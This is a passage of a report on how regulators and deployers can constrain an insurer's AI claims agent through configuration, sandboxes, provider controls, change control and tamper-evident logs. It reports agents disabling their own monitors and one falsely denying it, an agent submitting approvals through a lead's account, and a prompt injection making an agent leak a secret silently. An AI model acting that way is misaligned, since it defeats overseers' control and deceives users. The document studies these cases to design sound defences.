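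Separate ranges cannot express every limit. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers of self-driving cars and aircraft describe safe operating conditions partly through ranges, such as a car's speed, and partly through relations, such as how its tightest possible turn depends on that speed. The insurer's approval rule is also a relation, because whether a €500 payment needs approval depends on how much the agent has already paid on the same claim.

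### Settings, counts and behaviour

The limits in the table fall into three classes. An inspector can check some by reading configuration files, others by counting log entries, and the rest only by observing how the agent or its reviewers behave.

The model version, the tools, the ban on running code and the permitted hosts all appear in configuration files. Such files are the most common way to set an agent's boundaries among the products surveyed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Software can check the files exactly and with almost no effort, if they contain the limits. Abdo and Brom cite a search of 10,008 code repositories in which fewer than 1% of agents' configuration files declared any permission boundaries.

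A file can also stay the same while its effect changes. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) describes files that refer to other files, which may hold the actual rules and thresholds. An inspector who compares only the approved file's fingerprint, a short code that changes whenever the file does, would miss a new threshold stored elsewhere. The insurer therefore needs to fingerprint every file that the approved one refers to. A supplier can similarly alter a tool after the insurer has vetted it. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, note that attackers exploit this because the altered tool is still trusted. The insurer also needs to read plain-language instructions as well as code. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, estimate that about one in seventeen shared instruction packages for agents loosens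 human oversight.

Settings may not take effect as written, so the insurer also tests them by trying to run a program and to reach a fourth address, both of which the files forbid.

The insurer can check limits on tool calls and approved payments by counting them, but it needs a complete log to do so. An instruction telling the agent to stay within 40 calls would not show that it had complied. Abdo and Brom report that when Dhruv and colleagues stated limits only in the agents' instructions, the agents exceeded them, and one reached 67 rounds against a limit of 30.

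Some conduct does not appear in settings or counts. For example, the agent might obey an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an e-mail. The insurer can test for this with made-up claims, but such tests only sample the agent's behaviour. An agent with a true failure rate p passes all of n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 300 tests without a failure, an inspector can be 95% confident only that the agent fails less than about 1% of the time. Even this assumes that the tests resemble real claims and that the agent treats them the same way.

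Where possible, a regulator should turn a limit on behaviour into a limit on settings. A rule such as "The agent must not send customers' data to outsiders" is hard to test. If the rule instead requires the e-mail tool to accept only the address on the claim file, an inspector can test it in a minute by trying another address. The agent could still send one customer's details to another customer, but inspectors would have much less to check by sampling.

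### Approvals that nobody reads

Human approval is the hardest limit to test. The payment service can confirm that an approval exists, but it cannot confirm that the handler read the request or even gave the approval. Abdo and Brom cite a twelve-week study of a financial technology startup that required each code change to be approved by someone other than its author. Of the 263 changes merged into the main code after the rule took effect, 71 had only an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. The insurer's handlers should therefore approve payments with something the agent cannot use, such as a physical security key.

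Asking people to approve more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets 500 and, by the 300th, is clicking "Approve" out of habit. It shows that safety is highest when the system refers only some actions to a person.

Handlers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are reviewing properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing an AI agent were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an agent's work and found that people located errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A signed declaration that the handlers read every request would therefore be weak evidence, even if they all believed it.

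*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking other measures, including approvals per hour, the time spent on each, how often reviewers override the agent and how many planted errors they catch. Time is the easiest of these to fake, because a handler can leave a request open without reading it. But a median of four seconds on ten-page claims would still show that handlers aren't reading them.

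Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests comparing the override rate with the agent's measured error rate. If audits show that 3% of the agent's large payment requests are wrong, a handler who has approved 1,000 in a row has probably approved about 30 wrong ones. Ghanem also suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. His framework is conceptual and draws on earlier studies of how people come to rely on automation, and he reports no new experiment.

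Planted faulty requests give the clearest evidence, because the insurer knows in advance that they should be refused. Under the table's criterion, handlers must refuse at least 16 of 20. A team that catches 90% of faulty requests would pass about 96% of the time, while a team that catches half would pass less than 1% of the time. A team that refuses everything would always pass, so the insurer must also check how many valid requests its handlers turn down. The planted requests should copy real past mistakes, or handlers may learn to recognise them. The payment service must block the planted requests even if a handler approves them.

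### Limits that software can read

Once a limit has definite parts, the deployer can write it in a form that software can check. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a structured file with ten sections, including scope, rules, monitoring and change management. Each rule names the actor, the action, its object and a condition, and allows the action, denies it or refers it to a person. A policy engine, a program that applies such rules to each action, could use the file directly.

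In one of Mavračić's examples, a bank's payments agent may pay up to 2,000 by itself if the customer has passed an identity check, the risk score is below 0.70, the payee is not new and a few other conditions hold. A second rule refers riskier payments to a person, and a third blocks payments in cases such as a sanctions match. None of these rules covers a low-risk payment of 2,500 to a familiar payee, which is too large for the agent to make alone but triggers neither referral nor refusal. Unless the card has a further rule or a default for such cases, the software has no instruction to follow. The safest default is to refuse whatever no rule allows. Oswal and Cadeddu's system does this and records the attempt, so that staff can decide whether to write a rule for it.

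The banking card also sets a target of 1% for payment attempts that end in a policy breach, and lists a few breaches that count as immediate failures, such as paying a sanctioned party. At 10,000 attempts a month, that rate would mean 100 breaches. A regulator that adopted this format would need to decide which limits, if any, can have a tolerance.

Mavračić tested the format by running example cards for banking, medical triage and military planning through an automatic validator. The validator catches faults such as an expiry date before the start date. It can show that a card is well formed but not whether an agent obeys it, and the paper reports no trial with a running agent.

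Gertler and colleagues propose a broader record of everything around the model, including its tools, permissions and sandbox (the isolated environment that restricts what it can reach). The record would list which parts may change and who can authorise a change. For each run, it would also include the configuration at the start, any material changes and the state at the end. They used public documentation to fill in an illustrative entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They say Claude Code does not itself produce any of these three records for individual runs, so meeting a regulator's requirement for them would take new software. Outside parties could also publish limits. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file in which website owners state what visiting agents may do.

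Structured limits also make test results more useful. Marino and Lane argue that an automatic test should identify the rule and the component at fault, because engineers can't tell where to start from "non-compliant" alone. A result such as "Tools: web search is not on the approved list" would identify both.

### Change control

The regulator approves the configuration it has seen, so the insurer needs rules for changing it. Zietsman describes how the aviation standard DO-330 handles changes to qualified software tools. If nothing relevant has changed, the qualification remains valid. If only the operating environment has changed, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must requalify it after analyzing which earlier findings still hold. A change matters if it affects what the tool's output is used to show, regardless of the change's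 size.

Medical regulation offers a way to avoid a fresh application each time. According to Zietsman, the US Food and Drug Administration has manufacturers define in advance how an algorithm may change, and which performance specifications would trigger a new submission. A division for the insurer might look like this:

| Change | What the insurer must do |
|---|---|
| New tool, new host or permission to run code | Obtain approval first |
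| Higher payment threshold or larger call budget | Obtain approval first |
| Different model version | Obtain approval first |
| New wording in the agent's instructions | Repeat the behavioural tests and give notice; obtain approval first if the wording concerns payments or refusals |
| Lower payment threshold | Give notice and test the handlers again |
| Call budget anywhere from 30 to 40 | Record the change, which the approval already covers |
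| Pausing the agent in an emergency | Act at once and give notice afterwards |

Lowering the threshold can make the agent less safe, even though it tightens the limit. Cutting it from €2,000 to €500 might send handlers several times as many requests, and they could start approving them unread. Removing a tool can also do harm. Without the policy look-up, the agent might pay claims that the policy doesn't cover.

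Small configuration changes can add up to a loss of control that no single change necessarily reveals. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that loosens a test of its own work, then gives a new tool permission to alter data, and finally switches off the approval that governed the tool. The insurer should therefore compare each new configuration with the approved one, not just with the previous one.

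Changes to instructions are difficult to grade automatically. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) compares two versions by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number that appear in either. If someone adds one new word to a text with 100 distinct words, the score is 100/101, or 0.99. The paper's provisional scale treats any score of 0.80 or higher as low risk, even though the added word could be "not". A fingerprint would detect the change but couldn't show whether it mattered, so the insurer repeats its behavioural tests after any rewording.

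The provider can also force a change. The insurer can stay on its approved version when the provider releases a new model, but once the provider withdraws that approved version, the insurer must get approval for a replacement or stop the agent. The insurer should apply well before the withdrawal date and include results from running the new model on past claims with payments switched off. If the approval doesn't arrive in time, handlers take over.

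A limit that works for one model can fail for another, even if nothing else changes. Dhruv and colleagues had several models do the same task, translating old physics code, in the same software. Claude Opus 5 used between 25 and 30 tool calls for each file it completed, while Claude Sonnet 5 used between 130 and 148. The insurer's budget of 40 calls might be enough for one model but stop another halfway through most claims.

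Systems with similar accuracy scores can also need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The insurer's application should therefore estimate how many requests the new model would send to handlers. *Soei* (2026) proposes that an agent automatically lose some of its autonomy if a model upgrade worsens its results on repeated tests. For the insurer, this could mean letting the agent draft payments but not send them.

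A provider might also change its safety filters or other software around the model without changing the version name, so the insurer's name check would still pass. Running a fixed set of past claims every week might reveal the change, but only if it affected the results for those claims. The insurer would do better with a contract that requires the provider to announce such changes in advance.

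## Enforcing limits through the provider's API and the sandbox

The insurer could instruct its agent to contact only the three permitted hosts. It could also put a firewall around the agent's machine that blocks every other connection. Both measures express the same limit, but the firewall needs far less checking.

If the limit exists only in the instructions, the agent might break it on any claim, so the insurer has to monitor every claim or rely on samples. Even after 300 clean tests, the failure rate could be about 1%, which would mean 200 breaches for an insurer that settles 20,000 claims a month. A firewall applies a fixed rule to every connection, and the outcome stays the same until somebody changes the rule or finds a way around it. The insurer can test the rule, record every change to it, and repeat the test daily in case a change went unrecorded.

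These few checks matter a great deal because a broken firewall exposes every claim at once. Who can change the rule also matters, because the insurer's own administrators control most of the settings that providers offer. These settings can stop the agent or a careless engineer from exceeding a limit, but an administrator can often lift the limit within minutes.

### Limits that the provider can enforce

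Every request from the agent to the model goes through the provider's API, so the provider can refuse it before the model answers. Ansari compared what four large providers offered for this purpose, using copies of their documentation from 22 May 2026. The comparison covers AWS more briefly than the others. In the table, tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and a schema is a formal description of how a tool call must be structured.

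| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Vertex AI | AWS Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Limits by organisation and workspace | Roles by organisation and project; list of permitted network addresses | Permissions by project and resource; separate consent for the most advanced models | Permissions by account and role |
| Rate limits | Requests and tokens per minute | Six measures, including requests and tokens per minute and per day | Adjustable quotas for each measure | Adjustable quotas by region and model |
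| Tool calls | Schema check on the server | Schema check on the server | Schema check on the server | Customer defines its tools in a schema |
| Sandbox | Reference design for customers to run | Ready-made isolated environment | Network perimeter and code sandbox | Left to the customer |
| Suspension | Published steps from slowing access to ending it | Advance notice of model withdrawals | Revocation terms for the most advanced models | Standard withdrawal procedures |

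The agent's software identifies itself to the API with a key, which works like a password. According to *Workspaces*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, every request runs in one workspace. A workspace is a division of the customer's account that can have its own spending cap and rate limits. Some keys work in a single workspace, while others let the software specify a workspace for each request. The insurer should give its agent a single-workspace key. Otherwise, a change in the software could move the agent to a workspace with looser limits.

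OpenAI lets customers restrict their API keys to a list of network addresses. This would stop somebody from running a copy of the agent at home with a stolen key. But if somebody ran a second copy inside the insurer's own network, OpenAI could not distinguish it from the first, because both would use a valid key from a permitted address.

The API can enforce the model version limit quite firmly. OpenAI's *Admin APIs* describes a setting that restricts a project, OpenAI's equivalent of a workspace, to a list of permitted models. If the insurer lists only its approved, dated version, the agent cannot use another model through that project, even if an engineer changes the agent's settings. By contrast, comparing the version name in each reply reveals a wrong model only after it has answered. Customers can list forbidden models instead, but then every new model is available until somebody adds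 it to the list. The restriction covers only one project, and an organisation can create up to 2,000 by default, according to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*. The insurer therefore has to keep other projects' keys away from the agent.

Rate limits are a poor substitute for the insurer's budget of 40 tool calls per claim. In May, Anthropic allowed customers in its lowest tier 50 requests a minute and those in Tier 4 up to 4,000. At one tool call per request, an agent in the lowest tier could use up its 40 calls in 48 seconds and then keep going. The provider doesn't know which requests belong to which claim, so the software that passes calls to the tools has to count the calls for each claim. A rate limit does bound the damage from a runaway agent, which could make at most 72,000 requests a day in the lowest tier.

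A spending cap has a similar effect. Mistral AI suspends a workspace's API access once the workspace reaches its monthly limit, according to *Manage Workspace usage and limits*. Access returns the next month, or as soon as an administrator raises the limit. OpenAI's spend alerts only notify the customer's staff, so the agent could keep running until somebody reads the message.

The insurer also needs to know if anyone has loosened these settings. Software can read a workspace's current limits through Anthropic's *Rate Limits API* and compare them with the expected values. It should do this regularly because Anthropic sometimes adjusts limits itself. OpenAI's audit logs list recent configuration changes and user actions.

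Providers can control some tools directly. In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, Anthropic runs the agent's loop, and its servers execute a set of built-in tools and any tools the customer connects through MCP, a common standard for linking models to other software. Anthropic's *Permission policies* gives three options for these tools: the server can run every call automatically, wait for approval each time, or evaluate each call and then run it, deny it or pause. According to Anthropic, the session waits indefinitely for a response to an approval request, so a payment awaiting approval would stay on hold if nobody responded.

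These policies don't cover tools that run in the customer's own application. If the insurer's payment tool works that way, Anthropic can see that the model has requested a payment of €1,500, but not what the insurer's software does with the request. Connecting the tool through MCP would bring it under the policies, but they wouldn't fit the insurer's limit well. Requiring approval would send every payment, however small, to a handler. Leaving the decision to Anthropic's server would work only if the server had a record of how much the insurer had already paid on the claim. The insurer could create separate tools for small and large payments, but its payment service would still have to keep the running total.

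Schema checks have a similar weakness. The provider can reject a payment request that lacks a claim number or has words where the amount should be. A schema might also cap each payment, but not the total for a claim. The insurer writes the schema, so if an engineer added a web-search tool, the provider would check calls to that tool as well. To hold the insurer to its five tools, the provider would have to store the approved definitions and refuse any request that departed from them. A regulator could ask for this, and for a rule that the insurer cannot change the stored copy without the regulator's consent.

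The provider can also cut off the agent's access. Under its published procedure, Anthropic first slows access for customers who break its usage policy, then suspends it and finally ends it. The insurer can act faster by archiving the agent's workspace, which disables all of the workspace's keys. Archiving is permanent, so the insurer could not use it in routine tests. Either measure stops the model, but a payment the agent has already requested may still go through. The insurer therefore also needs a way to stop payments at the payment service.

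Oswal and Cadeddu built a switch that their system checks before every action, so a stop takes effect at the agent's next action instead of when its credentials expire. The check must be fast because it delays every action, and they add that operators hesitate to use a slow one.

### What the sandbox restricts

The provider cannot see what happens on the machine where the agent's software acts. The sandbox limits the files the agent can read and change there, the programs it can start, the credentials it holds and the network addresses it can reach.

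The insurer's agent needs to read its instruction files but not change them, so the insurer can make them read-only. The insurer can also remove the programs that run scripts and block the claims software from starting other programs. The agent might still write code in a reply, but it could not run it.

If the agent holds the credential for the payment service, a fraudster's e-mail might trick the agent into revealing it. In the cloud environments of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a proxy that relays traffic between the sandbox and the outside can add the credential after a request has left the agent's machine, so the agent never sees it. This prevents theft of the credential but not misuse, because a deceived agent can still send a harmful request to a permitted host, and the proxy will add the credential to that request.

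The agent should also have its own credentials. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that if it borrows an employee's, later records will not show whether the agent or the employee took an action.

Default settings can undermine the limit on network access. According to Anthropic, an environment in its Managed Agents can reach almost any address unless the customer selects limited networking. In limited mode, it can reach the listed hosts and any groups of addresses the customer has enabled. An example configuration from Anthropic selects limited networking but also allows access to sites that distribute software packages and code. This suits a programming agent, but an insurer that copied the example would open connections that its claims agent doesn't need.

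The list of hosts also doesn't restrict the provider's web-search and page-fetching tools. An agent limited to three hosts could still read the rest of the web through them, and trying to connect to a fourth host from the sandbox would not reveal this. The insurer has to keep these tools off the agent's tool list as well.

Pluto Security tested the network controls in Managed Agents and found that they blocked every forbidden connection it attempted, but that the sandbox could also reach six unlisted hosts that the platform uses for its own operations. The insurer's test requires that only three hosts connect, so a complete test would fail even with the settings exactly as approved. The insurer should ask the regulator to include the platform's hosts in the approved configuration, or choose a sandbox without them.

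Even a perfect firewall cannot enforce the payment threshold. The amount is inside the request, so the payment service has to check it.

### Who runs the sandbox

In May, Ansari found that only OpenAI clearly offered a ready-made sandbox for tools, while the other three providers mainly gave customers guidance for building their own. Anthropic's documentation now describes both sandboxes on its own infrastructure and self-hosted ones. An outside company can also run the sandbox. Cloudflare's *Set up Claude Managed Agents* describes an arrangement in which Anthropic runs the agent's loop and Cloudflare supplies the sandbox, outbound traffic control, e-mail and custom tools. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* also names Daytona and Modal as sandbox operators.

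If the insurer runs its own sandbox, all the evidence about the sandbox comes from the insurer. If another company runs it, the regulator can ask that company too, but it knows only part of what happened. In Cloudflare's arrangement, Anthropic could report what the model requested, and Cloudflare could report which connections followed. An inspector would need both records to trace a single claim. The insurer would still choose the settings at both companies, so neither could tell from its own records whether the regulator had approved them.

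According to Anthropic, a deployer's engineers can log in to a Daytona sandbox remotely during a session, or pause the sandbox and restore it later. This helps them repair faults, but it also lets someone change the agent's environment between tests. The insurer should record every login and require a new test whenever a sandbox is restored.

### Testing by attempting forbidden actions

For each control, the insurer should attempt something forbidden and confirm that it fails. It should also attempt something similar that is permitted and confirm that it succeeds, because otherwise a firewall test would appear to pass if the whole network were down. The table gives one pair of attempts for each of six controls.

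| Control | Attempt that must fail | Attempt that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Request a different model with the agent's key | Request the approved version |
| Account access | Use the agent's key from outside the insurer's network | Use it from the agent's machine |
| Files | Add a line to the agent's instructions | Read the instructions |
| Programs | Run a one-line script | Start the claims software |
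| Credentials | Find the payment service's password in the sandbox | Send a valid test request through the proxy |
| Network | Connect to a test address that the insurer owns | Connect to the claims server |

The tests should run inside the sandbox with the agent's own permissions, except for the attempt to use the key elsewhere. An administrator's laptop may face different restrictions, so a refusal there would be weak evidence that the agent would be refused too. The tests should also check the system as it is found, without restarting it first.

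An ordinary script should make the attempts, not the model. If the insurer asked its agent to visit a forbidden website and the agent declined, the insurer would learn about the model's behaviour but would not have tested the firewall. The model might still comply later if a fraudster phrased the request more cleverly.

Each attempt must be harmless even if the block fails. For the network test, the insurer should use an address on a server it owns. The server's records will then show whether anything arrived, which is better evidence than an error message in the sandbox. The unapproved transfer of €2,001 should go to another of the insurer's own accounts.

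A fixed script can only try the routes its writer thought of. In Anthropic's environment, for example, the six attempts in the table would not reveal that the agent could reach the web through the provider's search tool. The insurer should add a new attempt whenever it learns of a fault, at its own company or elsewhere, and occasionally pay outside testers to look for unlisted routes.

### Why controls must lie outside the agent's reach

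Oswal and Cadeddu consider checks inside the agent's own program the most common kind and the weakest. Such a check can fail when the agent fails. The same team maintains both, often changing them in the same software update and under the same pressure to get the product working. If the insurer's call counter were part of the agent's program, a fault that made the agent repeat an action endlessly might also stop the counter. If the agent could edit the counter's files, it could raise its own budget.

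An agent may weaken a control without any hostile purpose. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which its agents had weakened systems that monitored them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that both cases arose in internal coding jobs and that OpenAI had seen several others in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

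This handful of cases shows that an agent with ordinary permission to edit code may also be able to edit the code that monitors it, though there are too few cases to show how often this happens. They also show that an agent's own account of its actions is poor evidence that a control is still in place.

The insurer's claims agent cannot edit or run code, so it has no comparable opportunity. But the insurer's engineers may well use a coding agent to maintain the claims software, and that agent could remove the call counter while tidying the surrounding code. The insurer should therefore keep the counter, the firewall's rules and the payment threshold in systems that no agent has permission to change. One person should make any necessary changes, and another should approve them.

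Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that a company can distribute permission settings for Claude Code to all its developers, but that individual developers can customise them. A developer could therefore relax a rule set this way. Claude Code also supports managed policies, which would better suit a limit that the insurer has promised a regulator to keep.

### OpenAI's controls on its own research systems

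OpenAI has described unusually strong controls for the models it is still developing. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training gained limited internet access that OpenAI had meant to block. OpenAI's monitoring detected this, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In October, OpenAI announced that it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

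OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and release to customers. During research, sandboxes restrict the files, tools and network resources that a model can use. Virtual machines, which act as separate computers within one physical machine, keep jobs apart. OpenAI also blocks the training machines' internet access through both the network and the cloud infrastructure, so one misconfigured sandbox should not be enough to let a model out.

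OpenAI accepts that a more capable model might still get past these barriers, so its strongest models continually test the barriers by trying to reach the real internet, leave the sandbox or communicate with other isolated agents. This works like the insurer's script of forbidden attempts, except that a model can invent new attempts. It is also much more expensive. Few deployers could afford to do it continuously, but a provider or sandbox operator could do it for all its customers.

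OpenAI has also built Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of a job's model. If they find a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the servers that run the model check whether it still has permission and refuse the request. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay of up to 35 seconds, which occurs because the servers briefly cache permissions.

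The servers enforce the stop, so researchers don't have to build an off switch into each job. The servers are also a good place for the block because an agent needs the model's output to choose its next action. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers until it works again. Control Room covers every research job that uses a frontier model, and OpenAI is extending it to other research.

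If the insurer's agent made one payment a second and had no cap, a stop that took 35 seconds could let another 35 payments through. The 35 seconds start at the decision to intervene, so the agent would also have made payments before anyone noticed the fault. The insurer still needs a payment service that can refuse each improper transfer.

Refusing everything when a control fails means that a technical fault in the control system also blocks legitimate work, as Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge. The insurer can accept this if it has enough handlers to take over. Otherwise, its engineers will be tempted to bypass the control after the first long outage.

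These measures apply to OpenAI's internal systems, so a regulator could not count them as controls on the insurer's agent. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that research settings differ from those where customers use released models, partly because a model in development may not have finished its safety training. OpenAI serves customers through a more centralised system with its own shutdown procedures. A regulator could still ask deployers to copy parts of the design, especially a stop that operates outside the agent and a mechanism that blocks further actions if the control fails.

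### Deployers with several providers, or none

Each provider can enforce limits only on the requests it receives. If the insurer used both Anthropic and Mistral AI, with a limit of 50 requests a minute at each, its agent could make 100 a minute. With a spending cap of €5,000 at each, the insurer could spend €10,000. If one provider suspended the insurer, its software could move the agent to the other within seconds. A company might build this switch only to keep the agent running during outages.

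Ansari found that each of the four providers also filtered unwanted output differently. AWS sold a filter that customers could configure, while OpenAI offered a free checking service that customers had to call separately. Anthropic enforced its own policy on its servers. Google let customers set thresholds for several categories of harm and kept some other filters fixed. A condition such as "output filtering must be on" would therefore require different things of deployers depending on their provider. Using only one model doesn't fully solve this, since AWS and Google also offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms.

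The insurer could send all its requests through one gateway, a program that applies the same limits to every request before passing it to a provider. The firewall would then have to block every other route to a model. This would catch an engineer who connected the agent to an unapproved provider by mistake. But because the insurer would run the gateway, it could evade the limits by building a second route and leaving it out of its reports.

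Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. A deployer that runs one on its own machines has no provider to restrict access, slow the agent down or suspend it. Ansari bases the ratings on evidence from commercial providers and treats this case as a gap in what the ratings cover.

The gap extends to the model's own safeguards. Earlier research that Ansari cites showed that further training can remove a model's learned safety behaviour. Permission checks in the surrounding software can survive such retraining, unless whoever retrains the model also controls that software. A deployer that runs its own model usually controls both. A cloud company can at least shut down computers that the deployer rents from it, but it cannot shut down machines in the deployer's own building.

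Limits enforced at the point where the agent affects the outside world depend least on which model the insurer uses. The payment service can reject an unapproved transfer whether the request comes from Claude, a Mistral model or an open-weight model that the insurer runs itself. The regulator should therefore put the most important limits there, even though the insurer could still alter its own payment service. If the regulator doesn't trust the insurer, it could ask the bank to cap transfers from the agent's account and report any request to raise the cap. The bank doesn't know which transfers belong to the same claim, so it could limit the size of each payment but not the total paid on a claim.

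## Keeping logs that cannot be altered unnoticed

An inspector can test several of the insurer's limits only by counting entries in a log. If the log omits some tool calls, or someone has changed a payment amount, the insurer may pass a test it should have failed. Before relying on the count, the inspector needs to know which events the log covers, which program wrote it and whether anyone could have edited it since.

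### What the log must contain

Suppose a pipe bursts in a customer's kitchen. The agent pays the customer €1,800 on its own and then tries to pay the plumber €400, which would take the claim above the €2,000 threshold. The log of this claim might have eight entries:

| Entry | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent starts work | Fingerprint of the configuration in force |
| 2 | Tool call: read claim | File opened |
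| 3 | Tool call: look up policy | Policy number and clause found |
| 4 | Tool call: request payment | €1,800 to the customer; paid |
| 5 | Tool call: request payment | €400 to the plumber; refused, no approval |
| 6 | Approval | €400; handler's name; time spent on the request |
| 7 | Tool call: request payment | €400 to the plumber; paid under entry 6 |
| 8 | Tool call: e-mail customer | Address; fingerprint of the message |

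Each entry would also include the time, the claim number, the agent's identity and the model version named in the provider's latest reply.

The inspector can count six tool calls here, including the refused one, against the budget of 40. The payments add up to €2,200, and the approval came before the payment that crossed the threshold. A log of only the tool names would show three payment requests but not how much the agent had sent.

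Each configuration change needs its own log entry, with the old and new values and the names of the people who made and approved the change. The log would then show that an engineer had added a web-search tool, even if the engineer removed it before the next check.

The log must also show which version of a rule applied to each action. The insurer's threshold used to be €1,000, so an unapproved payment of €1,500 would have been a breach then but is allowed now. Oswal and Cadeddu keep every version of a definition unchanged and have each record point to the version in force at the time.

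Refusals are worth logging because they show that a control works, and a sudden cluster of them may be the first sign of a fraudulent e-mail or a faulty update. They can also flood a log, since an agent often responds to a refusal by trying again. For actions that no rule covers, Oswal and Cadeddu's system therefore keeps one row per type of action instead of one per attempt. The insurer can log every attempt without this problem, because refused calls count towards the budget of 40.

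It is easy to record too little about human decisions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough where people and AI systems share the work, because many serious failures come from confusion about who has which role, what someone has delegated or whether anyone exercised oversight. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published an article arguing similarly that an organisation chart is not evidence of oversight, and that the evidence should include the named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, what triggers an intervention and where problems go next. The insurer could keep most of this in a staff register and have entry 6 refer to it.

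In practice, logs often lack the agent's identity. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities. If two of the insurer's agents shared a key, the log could show that one of them had requested a payment but not which one.

### Why the agent should not write the log

The easiest way to produce a log is to have the agent report what it did. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. A user gave an agent an invented secret, asked it not to pass the secret on, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The web page the agent fetched contained an instruction to send the secret to an outside address without mentioning it. The agent sent the secret and told the user only the opening hours.

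The researchers' system, CORDE, did not prevent the leak, but it recorded it, so the user could find it afterwards. Before any of a user's data leaves the protected environment, the software around the model writes the exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason to a log. The data leaves only if the log confirms the entry. On a benchmark with frequent calls to outside services, this logging added only 0.44% to the time per task.

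CORDE protects users' privacy, but the insurer could use the same order of events at its gateway. The gateway would log each tool call, wait for confirmation and only then pass the call on. It would copy the actual request, including the amount and the payee, whereas the agent's account is more text from a model that may be mistaken or deceived. If the agent crashed halfway through a claim, the gateway's entries up to that moment would survive. The gateway should also log each outcome, because a request that timed out otherwise looks the same as one that the payment service paid. (The table of eight entries combines requests and outcomes.)

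This works only if the firewall blocks every route around the gateway and the agent has no permission to edit the log. Even then, the insurer owns the gateway. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that the same party usually writes, stores and displays an ordinary log of its own conduct. Such a log is good enough for finding software faults but not for settling a dispute.

Common standards don't yet solve the problem. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which many agents connect to their tools, recently gained a way for companies to control centrally which agents may reach which systems. But Duraphe (2026) reports in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that MCP has no built-in standard for logging or for tracing an action through several systems. Otsuka and colleagues note that it also leaves identity out of its scope by design. Two insurers using MCP could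 log different fields, and one might not record arguments at all, so a regulator would have to specify the fields it needs.

### Logging duties in the AI Act

The AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems are quite general. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and monitor its operation. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. These include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not mention tool calls or approvals for other high-risk systems, and it does not require any system's logs to be tamper-evident.

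Article 19, which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial services law keep their logs as part of the documentation that law already requires.

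The words "under their control" matter when several companies run parts of one system. If Anthropic runs the agent's loop and the insurer runs the payment service, each holds part of the record of a claim. Neither article requires them to combine the parts, so the insurer should secure access to Anthropic's part by contract.

These duties are not yet in force because they were postponed along with deployers' other duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. They probably would not apply to the invented insurer's agent anyway, although EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance supervisor, notes that existing insurance law already covers AI systems used in insurance. A regulator that wanted the log in the table would therefore have to require it as a condition of approval.

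Technical standards may eventually supply some of the detail. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European version of an international draft, defines common logging capabilities and a model for the information in a log. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are also drafting their own standard, prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which relies on the international one and links it to the Act. It has clauses on choosing which events to log, on retention, and on log protection and privacy. It also covers events that may indicate a substantial modification, which is close to what a regulator would need to detect a configuration change.

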